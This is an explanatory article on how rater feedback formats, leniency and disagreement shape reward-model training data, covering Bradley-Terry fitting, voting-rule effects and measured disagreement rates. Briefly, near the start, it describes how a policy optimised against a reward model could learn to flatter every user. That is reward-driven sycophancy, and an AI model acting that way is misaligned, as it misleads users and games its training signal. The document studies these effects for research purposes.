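# How feedback style and rater disagreement affect the data used to train reward models

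## What reward models are trained on

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output to predict how a person would judge it. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a number for the attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned high numbers. In a video game, the number can be the game's score, but there is no such score for a letter of condolence or an explanation of a tax rule, so developers ask people which answers they prefer and train a reward model to predict those preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to work from 2011 on learning from comparisons and describes uses in robotics, games and image generation as well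 as in language models.

The people who judge the outputs are raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers). In the standard set-up, their judgments are the reward model's only source of information about what counts as good. Some raters are harsher than others, some write a paragraph while others click a button, and two careful raters can prefer opposite answers. Raters also receive feedback from the managers and platforms that check their work. How that feedback affects their labels is a separate question from how the raters' own feedback affects the model.

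### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a user types, "My daughter is ten. Why is the sky blue?" and the language model writes two responses. Response A explains in two sentences that sunlight is a mix of colours and that air scatters blue light far more than red, so blue reaches the eye from all over the sky. Response B opens with "What a clever question!", compares light to a crowd of balls bouncing around in the air, and ends with the claim that sunsets look red because the sun cools down in the evening. The comparison suits a child, but the claim about sunsets is false, because evening sunlight looks red after crossing more air and losing much of its blue on the way.

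A rater reads two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and picks A. Her choice is one preference label. Developers collect many such labels on different prompts and adjust the reward model until the responses that raters preferred tend to get higher scores than the ones they rejected. Most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of A's score minus B's. Raters don't supply the scores, so training finds the ones that best fit their choices.

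The developers then train the policy, the model whose behaviour they want to change. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the process as a loop, in which raters go on to label new outputs from the changed policy. Using a reward model saves raters a lot of reading, because it can score answers that none of them has seen.

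The same survey points out that a reward model is trained to reproduce comparisons but then used to train a policy, and that this mismatch can produce a worse policy. If raters slightly preferred answers that open with a compliment, the reward model could learn that preference, and a policy trained to score highly might start complimenting every user. Some developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference labels, but those labels still reflect the raters' habits.

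### Five ways to judge the same response

The rater could have recorded her opinion of Response B in several other forms.

| Format | Her judgment of Response B | What the label keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | "A is better" | The order of the two responses | The size of the gap, the quality of either response, the reason |
| Choice with strength | "A is slightly better" | The order and a rough size of the gap | Whether both are good or both poor, the reason |
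| Score from 1 to 5 | 3 | A level of quality for B on its own | The reason, and any guarantee that another rater's 3 means the same |
| Thumbs up or down | Down | Which side of the rater's own bar B falls on | The distance from the bar, the reason |
| Written critique with a correction | "The bouncing balls suit a ten-year-old. The ending is wrong: sunsets are red because evening light crosses more air." | The merit, the fault, its place and the repair | A ready-made number, and any direct comparison with A |

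Developers of language models rely mostly on comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a comparison has a built-in reference point. Without one, a rater judging single items has to keep her own standard steady from one item to the next. But a plain choice between two responses forces raters to pick one even when they have no preference, so many designers add a third option. In *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data automatically, raters could choose A, B or a tie. Developers commonly treat a tie as a 50% chance that each response is better. Some also offer an "incomparable" option and drop those pairs from the data instead of keeping them as ties.

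Recording how strongly a rater prefers a response keeps more information than recording only the choice, and Kaufmann and colleagues cite work suggesting that it can help the model learn. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, a position paper on disagreement in language data, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses, and that absolute scores preserve finer differences between people's views. They recommend collecting feedback in several formats together.

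Paid raters may have to give every response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while users of a chat product do so only when they choose. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a voluntary rating indicates a very good or very bad reaction, and that developers should take into account how often each user gives one. A thumbs-down from someone who rarely rates responses probably means something different from a thumbs-down from someone who rates every answer.

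Written critiques keep the most information but are the hardest to turn into a score. Metz and colleagues describe one simple method, a sentiment classifier, which is a program that converts a comment into −1, 0 or +1. It might well turn the comment on Response B into a 0, since the rater liked one thing and disliked another. That score would leave out the explanation of sunsets, which is the most useful part of the comment.

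### Feedback style and the word "praise"

Feedback style is the mix of praise, criticism and correction in a person's feedback, how specific the feedback is, and what it is aimed at. This definition draws on Metz and colleagues, who sort feedback by intent and by target. A person may intend to evaluate what the system did, instruct it in what to do instead, or describe a general rule. For a text, the target can be a single word, a sentence, the whole response or the system's behaviour in general.

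Evaluative feedback is a judgment of how good something is, such as a score, a thumb, a reward or a punishment, without advice on how to improve it. Corrective feedback identifies what is wrong and how to fix it, or supplies a better version. A critique is a written comment on strengths, faults or both, with or without a correction. Kaufmann and colleagues use "critique" more widely, for any explicit judgment of one item on its own, including a bare "good" or "bad". A dissatisfied rater could express the same opinion of Response B in different styles by clicking thumbs-down, writing "weak ending", or explaining why sunsets are red.

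The feedback format limits how much of a rater's style can get into the data. In a forced pairwise choice, a rater who likes both responses and a rater who dislikes both give the same label if they prefer the same one. Scores, thumbs and comments can show how generous or severe a rater is. Raters can give corrections only if they have a text box or can edit the response.

"Praise" needs some care, because the word can refer to three separate things:

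- praise in a rater's feedback on a response, as in "the bouncing balls suit a ten-year-old";
- praise of the user inside a response, as in "What a clever question!";
- praise that a manager or a platform gives the rater for her work, as in "your labels this week were excellent".

How much a rater praises responses can vary independently of how often she prefers flattering ones. A rater who rarely praises any response may still pick the ones that flatter the user, and her labels would then push a policy towards flattery. Compliments to the rater normally stay out of the training data. They can affect the model only by changing how she works, perhaps how carefully she reads or how closely she follows the taste of whoever checks her labels.

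### Disagreement, inconsistency and how to measure them

A second rater comparing the two sky responses may pick B because he thinks a ten-year-old will remember the picture of the bouncing balls, and the slip about sunsets bothers him less. Or he may pick B because he misread the instructions or clicked the wrong button. Xu and colleagues classify labels that result from carelessness, misunderstanding or a faulty interface as errors, which better training or a better interface can reduce. They call legitimate differences of judgment human label variation and argue that dataset builders should preserve it. The recorded label is the same in both cases, and Xu and colleagues concede that telling errors from variation remains difficult in practice.

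A rater can also disagree with herself. She may choose differently when she sees the same pair a week later or with the responses in the opposite order, because she is tired or because the choice was close. To detect this, a developer has to show the same rater the same pair twice, since comparing her with other raters isn't enough.

Inconsistency of this kind limits how often raters can agree. If two raters share every opinion but each independently records the wrong choice on one pair in ten, they give the same label when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). They therefore agree on 82% of pairs, and an observer might wrongly attribute the other 18% to a difference in taste.

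That 82% is an agreement rate: the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to read and easy to misread, because two people who click at random will also agree some of the time, and they will agree more often if both favour the same button. Kappa is a version of the agreement rate that corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement to expect by chance, then

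kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance.

Leniency can make raters look more unanimous than they are. Suppose two lenient raters judge the same 100 responses, and each gives 80 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down. They both give a thumbs up to 68 responses and a thumbs down to 8, and they split on the other 24, so their agreement rate is 76%. But two people who clicked up 80% of the time without reading the responses would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of them. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore only (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. If two stricter raters each gave 50 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down and also agreed on 76 responses, chance agreement would be 0.50 and their kappa would be 0.52, about twice as high.

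Aggregation is the rule for turning several raters' labels into training data. Developers can take a majority vote, average the scores or keep every label. According to Xu and colleagues, major public preference datasets either have a single rater per item or reduce several raters' labels to one consensus label. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses, at first included only mean scores, and its makers later added the individual ratings. Individual ratings show disagreement that a mean does not. For example, scores of 3, 3 and 3 from three raters have the same mean as scores of 1, 3 and 5.

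### Human and AI raters in 2025 and 2026

People no longer do all of this judging, and it is hard to establish how much they still do. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families from five companies: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. He found that the companies mostly describe the format in which they collect preferences but give few details on how they select and train raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. Xu and colleagues, drawing on his survey, write that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

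There is some direct evidence that developers still use human raters. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing (attempts to provoke bad behaviour). Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. According to the summary, the company may also train on chats that users report through thumbs and other feedback buttons, and it trains on synthetic data, which AI models generate. The summary does not give the proportion of preference labels that came from people rather than machines.

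Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on model-generated data in a family of methods called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Developers write down their objectives, prompt a model to follow them, and use its output where they once used people's judgments. In research datasets, an AI rater can supply all the judgments. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model to score every response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers chose an AI rater to make their experiments larger and easier to repeat, and they state that they don't aim to replace human preference fully.

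Combining human and AI raters may work better than using either alone. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), agreement was highest for AI raters under human guidance, ahead of people without AI tools and AI raters alone. The paper describes AI raters as more reliable on mathematics and code, where a human rater may lack the expertise. High agreement doesn't guarantee good judgment, however. In *TaP*, AI raters agreed with one another more often than people did, but models with similar training could easily make the same mistakes.

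Some of the paid human work no longer consists of choosing the better answer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, follows Katya, a writer who found work through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what makes an answer ideal, and each task took several hours. According to the article, the work changed because chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough to use. Her next job was closer to traditional rating. She judged real conversations for how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right.

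Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Its experts write medical, legal and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct the answer, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on what such work pays. The same report lists Surge AI, a competitor with hundreds of thousands of gig workers, as a supplier of training data to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Most of these figures come from the companies themselves, and they cover many kinds of task, so they don't show how many people are still paid to compare two responses. They do suggest that a growing share of the paid work is corrective or descriptive. An expert's severity may also affect more of the data in this kind of work, because a demanding criterion applies to every answer that anyone later checks against it.

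## Theory: what a reward model learns from lenient, severe and disagreeing raters

What a reward model learns from preference labels depends on the Bradley-Terry formula and on how developers combine the labels before training.

### From votes to scores

If *d* is the gap between the scores of A and B, the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*d*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)).

A score gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because the formula uses only the gaps.

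Developers look for the scores that minimise a loss. In the usual form, given in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the loss for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. A choice assigned a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one assigned 10% adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add a lot.

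Suppose many raters compare the same two responses and a share *p* of them picks A. The average loss is

*L*(*d*) = −*p* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *p*) log(1 − σ(*d*)),

and its slope is σ(*d*) − *p*. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(*d*) equals *p*, which gives

*d* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

This is the log-odds of the vote share. If 70% of raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85.

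Many pairs have only one label, so *p* is 1, and training on such a pair alone would increase the gap without limit. In practice the gap stays finite, largely because a neural network gives similar scores to similar responses. In effect, *p* is the share of raters who chose responses like A over responses like B across many prompts.

Taking a majority vote before fitting widens the reward gap between A and B. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects do this and disregard the minority's votes as noise. If three raters come from a population split 70/30 in favor of A, their majority picks A with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and the gap grows to 1.29. With five raters, the probability is 0.837 and the gap is 1.64, nearly twice what it would be if developers kept every label. The reward model then correctly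 predicts how a panel of five would vote, but overstates how often a single user would prefer A.

The next stage of training can magnify the difference. In standard RLHF, a setting called β controls how strongly reward shapes the policy, and the ideal policy multiplies its original odds of giving A rather than B by exp(β × gap). If β is 2, the odds rise 5.4-fold when developers keep every label and 26-fold after votes of five. Lowering β would undo much of this, because majority voting stretches small and large gaps by similar factors. Votes of three multiply the gap by 1.50 for a 55/45 split and by 1.61 for a 90/10 split. But if some pairs have five labels and others have one, the stretch varies with the number of labels, and no single β can correct it.

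Picking a single winner can exaggerate its lead over the other responses, as a small study in Malaysia illustrates. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people whether chatbot responses to locally sensitive prompts were acceptable, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. The response in position C came top on only 14 prompts, but at least two of the three judges accepted it on 73. On 79% of prompts, two or more responses had majority approval. These results suggest that many of the losing responses had substantial support. They don't show that the winners were bad choices, because a person can accept two responses and still prefer one, and the researchers did not train a reward model.

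### Errors that look like disagreement

Some minority votes really are mistakes. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, model them as random flips, in which the chosen and rejected responses swap places with probability *f*. The recorded share for A is then

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If 90% of raters prefer A and 20% of labels flip, the share of labels favoring A is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the best-fitting score gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A still scores higher, as it will whenever fewer than half the labels flip. But careful raters who really split 74/26 would produce the same labels, so training would give the same scores.

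Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of up to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula implies. The researchers call this robust, but the percentages make the models look better than they are, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy were 65%, keeping 79% of it would leave 51%.

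Labeling errors do more damage when they are concentrated in one kind of comparison. Suppose raters skim long responses, so that 30% of labels flip on pairs of long responses and 5% on pairs of short ones. An 80/20 preference between two long responses then appears in the data as 62/38, which implies a reward gap of 0.49. A weaker 70/30 preference between two short responses appears as 68/32, which implies a gap of 0.75. The reward model would learn a larger gap for the short pair, even though raters have a stronger preference in the long pair.

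Wang and colleagues tried to find wrong labels by training ten reward models on the same data in different orders. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the models on average gave a higher score to the response labeled worse. Some of these labels are plainly wrong. In one pair, the response labeled better was "That's a tough one" and the other was a paragraph of advice on studying for a test. GPT-4 agreed with the original rater on only 16% of the 500 validation pairs where the models contradicted the label most strongly. However, the method compares each label with the prevailing pattern in the data, so it would also flag a careful rater with unusual taste, and GPT-4 may share the prevailing taste.

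An even split is ambiguous too. The vote is about 50/50 and the gap is 0 whether every rater is indifferent between A and B, or half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater can't separate these cases, but two per rater can, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. How long a rater takes to choose may also help, because it carries information about how strongly she feels.

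### A ceiling on accuracy

Disagreement also limits how well any reward model can predict a rater's choice. Suppose that on every pair a fraction *m* of raters favours the more popular response, and that two raters judge independently. By the same arithmetic as for the two raters who each slipped on one pair in ten, their agreement rate is

*a* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)².

OpenAI's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, a figure from an early instruction-following project. Setting *a* to 0.726 and solving gives

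*m* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2 = 0.836.

Even a perfect predictor, which always picks the more popular response, would match a single rater only about 84% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, the pair happened to go to a rater who preferred the less popular response.

The calculation assumes that every pair is equally hard, which real pairs surely aren't. If raters were instead unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement would still be 0.452 + 0.548 × 0.5 = 72.6%, but the best predictor would be right on all the easy pairs and half of the others, which is also 72.6%. Every other mix of difficulties falls between these two cases. An agreement rate of 72.6% therefore puts the ceiling between 73% and 84%, so a reward model with 75% accuracy might have a lot of room to improve or might already be as good as the labels allow.

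The maximum accuracy can be higher on a different test. If every pair is equally hard, the perfect predictor matches the majority of five raters about 97% of the time, because the other raters usually outvote an unusual choice. A predictor that knows who the rater is could also beat 84%, provided the raters disagree because of stable differences in taste rather than mistakes.

### Why the majority's favourite can lose

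Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the rater is. They prove that when developers pool labels affected by hidden context and fit the Bradley-Terry model, the scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that uses the average probability that a rater prefers a response to another. With only two responses, the more popular one always gets the higher score, but with three or more, the more popular of two responses may get the lower score.

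Halpern and colleagues' theorem assumes unlimited labels, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a separate score for every response. Their proof uses the fact that, at the lowest loss, each response's average predicted chance of winning must equal its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher average predicted chance, so the scores must rank the responses in the same order as their win rates.

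Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40 and beats C by the same margin, so it is the majority's favourite. But everyone prefers B to C, which makes B's average win rate (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.70, against 0.60 for A and 0.20 for C. B gets the top score. If A's score is 0, the best-fitting scores for B and C are 0.31 and −1.24, and they imply these probabilities:

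| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No three scores can match all three vote shares, so the fit spreads the error across them and puts A and B in the wrong order. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same pattern of votes in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, with five people ranking three colours. They point out that the reversal depends entirely on C, since A would win without it.

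The result also depends on how common C is. If C makes up less than a fifth of the responses in the comparisons, with A and B equally common, A gets the top score after all. Raters don't control these proportions, because the language model generates the candidates, and it may well produce ten paraphrases of one answer and a single version of another. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a weakness that reward models inherit from Borda, and discuss a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours.

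The rule also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60% falsely reported the ranking A, C, B, B's win rate would drop to 0.40 and A would win with 0.60. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, in which the developer follows one person chosen at random. Ordinary paid raters probably have little motive to misreport their rankings, but an organised group of users might.

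### Choosing a rule for counting votes

Whether B is the wrong answer depends on what the developer is building. A is the first choice of 60% of raters and the last choice of the other 40%, while B is nobody's last choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda favours broad acceptability over depth of support, and critics complain that it can reward bland responses over distinctive ones. A developer of a general assistant might want to favour broad acceptability, but someone building a tool for writing comedy probably wouldn't.

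Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should make this choice deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. In their example, 23 people rank three options, and three voting methods pick different winners from the same rankings. Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which starts from the head-to-head majorities and drops the narrowest one when they form a circle, puts B first.

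More data can't settle which of these results is right. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that if a rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options always produces a consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, then it must follow one person's preferences regardless of everyone else's. Any other rule lacks at least one of these properties, and deciding which one to give up is a judgment about fairness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the argument to methods that train the policy directly on preference labels, since they too combine conflicting preferences by some rule, whether or not the developer chose it.

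How much weight to give strong preferences is another such judgment. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of its users are well off, find the information a slight nuisance and lose 1 unit of benefit each, while the other 20% gain 10 units each. Mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but users prefer leaving it out by 80 to 20, so the reward model scores leaving it out 1.39 higher. The researchers prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also warn that giving extreme preferences more weight could be dangerous.

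Some of the same theory supports those who defend pooling ratings into one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooled scores rank responses by average benefit if raters' opinions scatter around that average in the same way for every response. This condition may hold for carelessness or mild differences in taste, but it fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions are far more divided than on most of the chatbot's advice. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) acknowledges that Borda count also has formal guarantees, such as ranking X above Y if every voter prefers X to Y.

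*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct defence. It argues that RLHF works well in practice, despite violating many principles of voting theory, because most comparisons have only one rater. With one rater per comparison, every recorded vote share is 0% or 100%, and a response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the top score. For pairs with several raters, the paper recommends taking the majority vote before fitting. The reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the three-response example, A would come first.

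The defence is weaker than it looks if the aim is to serve a population and not just to fit the labels. Suppose one randomly chosen rater judges each pair in that example. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time, B wins both of its 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle in the remaining 24%. Across many similar prompts, the mix of these outcomes would reproduce the vote shares that led to Borda. Majority voting restores A, but it exaggerates narrow preferences.

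It also can't always produce a consistent ranking. If one majority prefers A to B, another majority prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, no set of scores can match all three preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, under general preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows. Real raters share many tastes, so cycles may be rarer in practice. Xiao and colleagues also concede that RLHF fails their proposed fairness test, which checks whether a model's range of responses reflects the preferences of different groups.

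Voting theory is an imperfect guide to reward models because an election has a short list of fixed candidates, whereas a language model can write an enormous number of responses and changes as training proceeds. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines how such differences affect what the classic theorems imply for reward models. Even the guarantee about unanimous preferences can fail, because a real reward model's scores all depend on the same parameters and so can't be set independently. If a model could measure only length, and raters usually preferred longer answers, it would score the longer response higher even in a pair where every rater chose the shorter one. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that similar failures can occur in models with many features.

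### Lenient and severe scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on raters' true utilities, the benefit each person gets from a response, would recover the average benefit, which comparisons can't. Scores may capture how much each rater cares, but they aren't true utilities, because a rater's 4 out of 5 also depends on how generous she is.

Suppose a lenient rater would score response A 5 and response B 4, while a severe rater would score A 3 and B 2. Both prefer A by one point. If each rater scores both responses, A averages 4 and B averages 3. But if the severe rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, the dataset contains a 3 for A and a 4 for B. A reward model fitted to those scores would rank B above A, even though both raters prefer A. A developer who converted the two scores into a preference label would also record B as the preferred response.

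With many raters and random assignment, these accidents tend to cancel out, but not if severe raters see more of one kind of response. If a company sends technical answers to experts and chatty ones to general raters, and the experts mark harder, the reward model could learn that technical answers are worse.

Comparisons by a single rater avoid the problem. If a rater's score is the quality she sees plus a personal offset, the offset cancels when she compares two responses. A lenient rater who would score them 5 and 4 and a severe rater who would score them 3 and 2 both see a difference of 1. The same is true if a rater scores every response to a prompt and the developer uses only the differences. Comparisons remove only general severity, which lowers all scores equally. A rater who is harsh only about jokes will still prefer the response without one, and that preference will enter the reward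 model's training data. Leniency can also affect the data when raters record how strongly they prefer a response, since one person's "slightly better" may be another's "much better".

Developers who need absolute scores can normalise them by subtracting each rater's average. If the lenient rater averages 4.5 and the severe rater averages 2.5, the severe rater's 3 for A becomes +0.5 and the lenient rater's 4 for B becomes −0.5, so A is ahead again. This is accurate only if both raters saw responses of the same average quality. Suppose two equally strict raters receive different batches, one of poor responses averaging 2 and one of good responses averaging 4. A mediocre 3 from the poor batch becomes +1 and a good 4 from the other becomes 0, so normalisation ranks the worse response higher.

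Some developers might also divide by the spread of each rater's scores, so that someone who uses the whole scale doesn't count for more than someone who stays near the middle. This assumes that all raters care equally about the differences between responses, and it would shrink the low-income students' strong preference for hearing about the Pell Grant. Neither adjustment can restore a distinction that a rater never recorded. If a lenient rater gives both A and B a 5, they remain tied after normalisation, even if she thought A was clearly better.

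## Measurements of how often and why raters disagree

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the people who labeled training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The same year, Anthropic reported that its researchers agreed with its crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons. Two people who chose at random would agree half the time, so these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.26.

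However, OpenAI compared its raters with one another, while Anthropic compared its raters with the researchers who had ordered the labels. Crowd workers could always agree with one another and still agree with the researchers only 63% of the time, because they may share an idea of a good answer that differs from the researchers'.

### Agreement rates in newer datasets

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the individual labels behind two public datasets whose prompts come mainly from real users. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses, chose one or declared a tie, and recorded whether their preference was slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. The researchers treated a one-point gap between a rater's two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.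 They call preferences diverging if raters prefer opposite responses and at least one of those preferences is significant.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Raters per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

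Four raters have more chances to split than two, so a divergence rate of 39% doesn't mean that raters have become less united since InstructGPT. If any two raters agree 72.6% of the time and every pair of responses is equally hard to judge, about 84% of raters favour the more popular response in each pair. The chance that four raters all pick the same response is then 0.836⁴ + 0.164⁴ = 0.49, so four raters like OpenAI's would split on about half of all pairs, counting slight preferences.

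HelpSteer2 has fewer diverging pairs than MultiPref but more pairs in which raters significantly prefer opposite responses. The rating format may be part of the reason. If a HelpSteer2 rater gives one response a 2 and the other a 4, the scores count as a significant preference, whereas a MultiPref rater has to choose that label explicitly.

The kappas in the table also penalise large disagreements more heavily than ordinary kappas do. The penalty is the square of the distance between two ratings on a five-step scale from "A is significantly better" to "B is significantly better". Two raters with slight preferences for opposite responses are two steps apart, which gives a penalty of 4, while two with significant preferences for opposite responses are four steps apart, which gives 16. These kappas are therefore not directly comparable with the 0.45 for InstructGPT.

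Some public data understates how much raters disagreed. HelpSteer2 originally excluded examples with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to add them back to measure how often preferences diverged.

AI raters disagree too. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five AI models label responses about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe. Any two models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the responses, even when the same company had made both. The models were two versions of GPT-4o and three of Alibaba's Qwen, all old by now, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems. The researchers expect people to disagree more often, since earlier studies found higher disagreement among human raters on safety tasks.

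### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why preferences diverge, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they assigned the same causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Answers of 356 and 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
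| Format | Two styles of hot pot compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A more and a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified task | A request to act as a database server, which one response meets with a self-introduction and the other with a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
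| Safety | A question about physically disciplining a pet, which one response answers and the other rejects | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | A garbled sum that one response attempts and the other calls impossible | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting the premise of a question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
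| Errors in a response | A mathematics answer that names the wrong algorithm | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because many pairs have more than one cause of disagreement. Verbosity is the most common cause in both. Earlier research found that preference labels favour long responses overall, but Zhang and colleagues show that individual raters often differ over length. A reward model that learns only the average would score longer answers higher and miss the preference of people who wanted 53 words. The causes also depend on what users ask. Disputes over safety and the wording of refusals are common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

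Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater error. Xu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that under 25% of the disagreements are pure annotation errors. But the "errors" in the study's table are mistakes in the responses, such as an invented fact that one rater caught and another missed or thought unimportant. The table has no category for raters who clicked the wrong button, so it can't show how often that happened.

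Coders may also find a legitimate cause for disagreement too easily. Two responses to the same prompt nearly always differ in length, so a coder could attribute a disagreement to verbosity even if one of the raters had read neither response. The researchers coded only pairs with diverging preferences, so they couldn't check whether differences in length and format were any less common in pairs on which raters agreed.

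Agreement between the coders was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 for assigning exactly the same set of causes. The samples are also small, so the ten-point gap between the error rates in the two datasets could be chance. The broad finding that raters often have an understandable reason to prefer opposite responses is more secure than any single percentage. This matters for training because the reward models in the same study favoured one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

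### Raters who contradict themselves

A rater who gives an understandable reason for a label may still choose a different label if asked again. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related, which suggested that many of them had no settled opinion. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the labels used to train AI also come from raters with no settled opinion.

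Researchers looked for cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical items in PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and scored the responses on a 100-point scale. They found 683 cases, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. That rate is uncertain because the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 cases, and a rater may have good reason to score two different responses differently. A check in the paper's appendix, using the same similarity threshold on 43,933 pairs, gave a rate of 55%.

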